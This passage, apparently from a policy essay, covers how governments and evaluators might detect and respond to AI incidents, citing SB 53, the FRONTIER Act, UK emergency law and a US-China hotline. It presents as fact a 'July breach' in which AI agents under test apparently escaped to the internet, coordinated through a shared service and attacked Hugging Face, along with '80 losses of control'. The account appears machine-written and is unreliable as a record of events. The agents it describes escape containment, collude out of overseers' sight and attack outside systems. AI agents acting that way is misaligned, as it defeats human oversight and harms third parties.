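Employee-like access matters because much of the July failure happened in ordinary conversations at work. METR could study the agents only after the breach, and OpenAI limited the study to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July. An evaluator at OpenAI in June might have heard the on-call staff discuss the message board and asked why the test was still running.

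Embedded evaluators lack the regulatory backing of the bank supervisors to whom Amodei compared them, as Karpf objected. American regulators permanently assign examiners to the largest banks. These examiners can demand records and interview staff, and if a bank ignores a warning, the regulator can fine it, restrict its business or remove its managers. An AI company, by contrast, can withdraw its invitation to evaluators just when their findings become embarrassing.

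A supervisor with legal powers may not use them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Examiners had seen many of the weaknesses but had not forced the bank to fix them in time. Evaluators who spend years among a developer's staff could become just as slow to insist on fixes.

A law could reduce both problems by letting evaluators take an unresolved warning to a government agency after a fixed period, and forbidding the company to dismiss them for doing so. The FRONTIER Act contains part of this idea, as it would give the outside organisations that monitor the largest developers 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the government.

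### Governments' own emergency plans

If a warning arrives, a government needs its own plan. The United Kingdom's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 doesn't mention AI, but it gives ministers broad powers to make temporary regulations in an emergency, which includes a threat to the supply of money, energy or water. The hypothetical attack on bank payments could qualify. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case.

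Ministers could use these powers to close bank branches or commandeer equipment. They could not directly switch off a model running in an American data centre, so they would need cooperation from the developer or the US government. Britain has an advantage in its AI Security Institute, whose more than 100 technical staff could help ministers understand what the model was doing. But the institute is a research body and has no power to order a shutdown.

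In September 2026, when Trump hosted a Chinese state visit, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline would be most useful when neither government knows who is behind an attack, as at the start of RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise. If Chinese officials could quickly say that an agent had escaped from a company's test, American officials would be less likely to treat its actions as an attack by China.

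A hotline works only if someone answers and the other side believes them. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Governments also can't report what their companies haven't told them. In July 2026, the US government could not have warned anyone about OpenAI's agents before OpenAI knew that they had attacked Hugging Face.

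China revised its national emergency plan in 2025 to include risks from AI. The country's emergency system has four phases: prevention, warning, response and recovery. That year, James Zhang, Miles Kodama and colleagues proposed that safety policies like those of Western developers could serve the prevention and warning phases. A developer would test each model before release, and a worrying result would alert officials and trigger safeguards agreed in advance.

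The proposal would connect a company's capability thresholds to people with the authority to act, which few Western policies do. It would do less for the other two phases, response and recovery, because company policies contain little about them, as Mengesha found. It also depends on tests before release, and the July breach happened during such a test.

### Whether governments learn enough to act

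California's confidential summaries of internal risk are the closest thing to an early warning in American law, but they give officials only the company's opinion. A summary that OpenAI's leaders wrote in early July would have been as mistaken as a briefing to Congress.

To catch such errors, officials need some evidence that the company hasn't interpreted, such as logs or an evaluator's notes. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warned that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The warning has proved largely accurate. OpenAI disclosed the July breach itself, outside researchers found the posts on the German wiki, a nonprofit noticed the missing risk tiers, and the state learned of the 80 losses of control during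 an investigation.

SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, and these employees may know more than any official document contains. The FRONTIER Act would let anyone report an incident to the government but includes no such protection, so an engineer who reported one could lose their job.

California's emergency office may share the incident reports it receives with the governor, legislators and federal agencies, but the public can't obtain them through a records request. From 2027 the office will publish anonymised summaries, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. Secrecy is reasonable for a flaw that nobody has fixed. But there are so few frontier developers that officials may have to make the summaries very vague to hide which company was involved, and a hospital trying to protect itself would then learn little from them.

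Staffing is another limit. The Office of Emergency Services spends much of its time on fires, floods and earthquakes, and reading a risk assessment for a frontier model takes rare expertise. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report by Ziosi and others, urges California to build up the organisations that can evaluate models and to make sure the state receives enough information about serious incidents. Governments and companies compete for people with this expertise. One contributor to the report has since joined the emergency office, another has gone to Anthropic, and an adviser to the project now works at OpenAI.

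Federal plans have the same weakness. The FRONTIER Act would create an office in the Commerce Department but provide no money for it. The office could receive reports but not demand documents. The Cyber Safety Review Board, an earlier federal investigative body, also lacked that power and couldn't compel anyone to testify. It produced a detailed and critical report on a 2023 break-in at Microsoft, but it existed only by executive order. The Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, in the middle of an investigation into Chinese hacking of American phone companies.

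If OpenAI had phoned the emergency office on 29 May to report that some agents had reached the internet, a well-trained official would have asked how the agents got out, whether they could communicate with one another and which tests were still running. The answers to the last two questions might have revealed the shared software service that the agents later used to organise the attack. But SB 53 gave the office no power to require answers or stop the tests.
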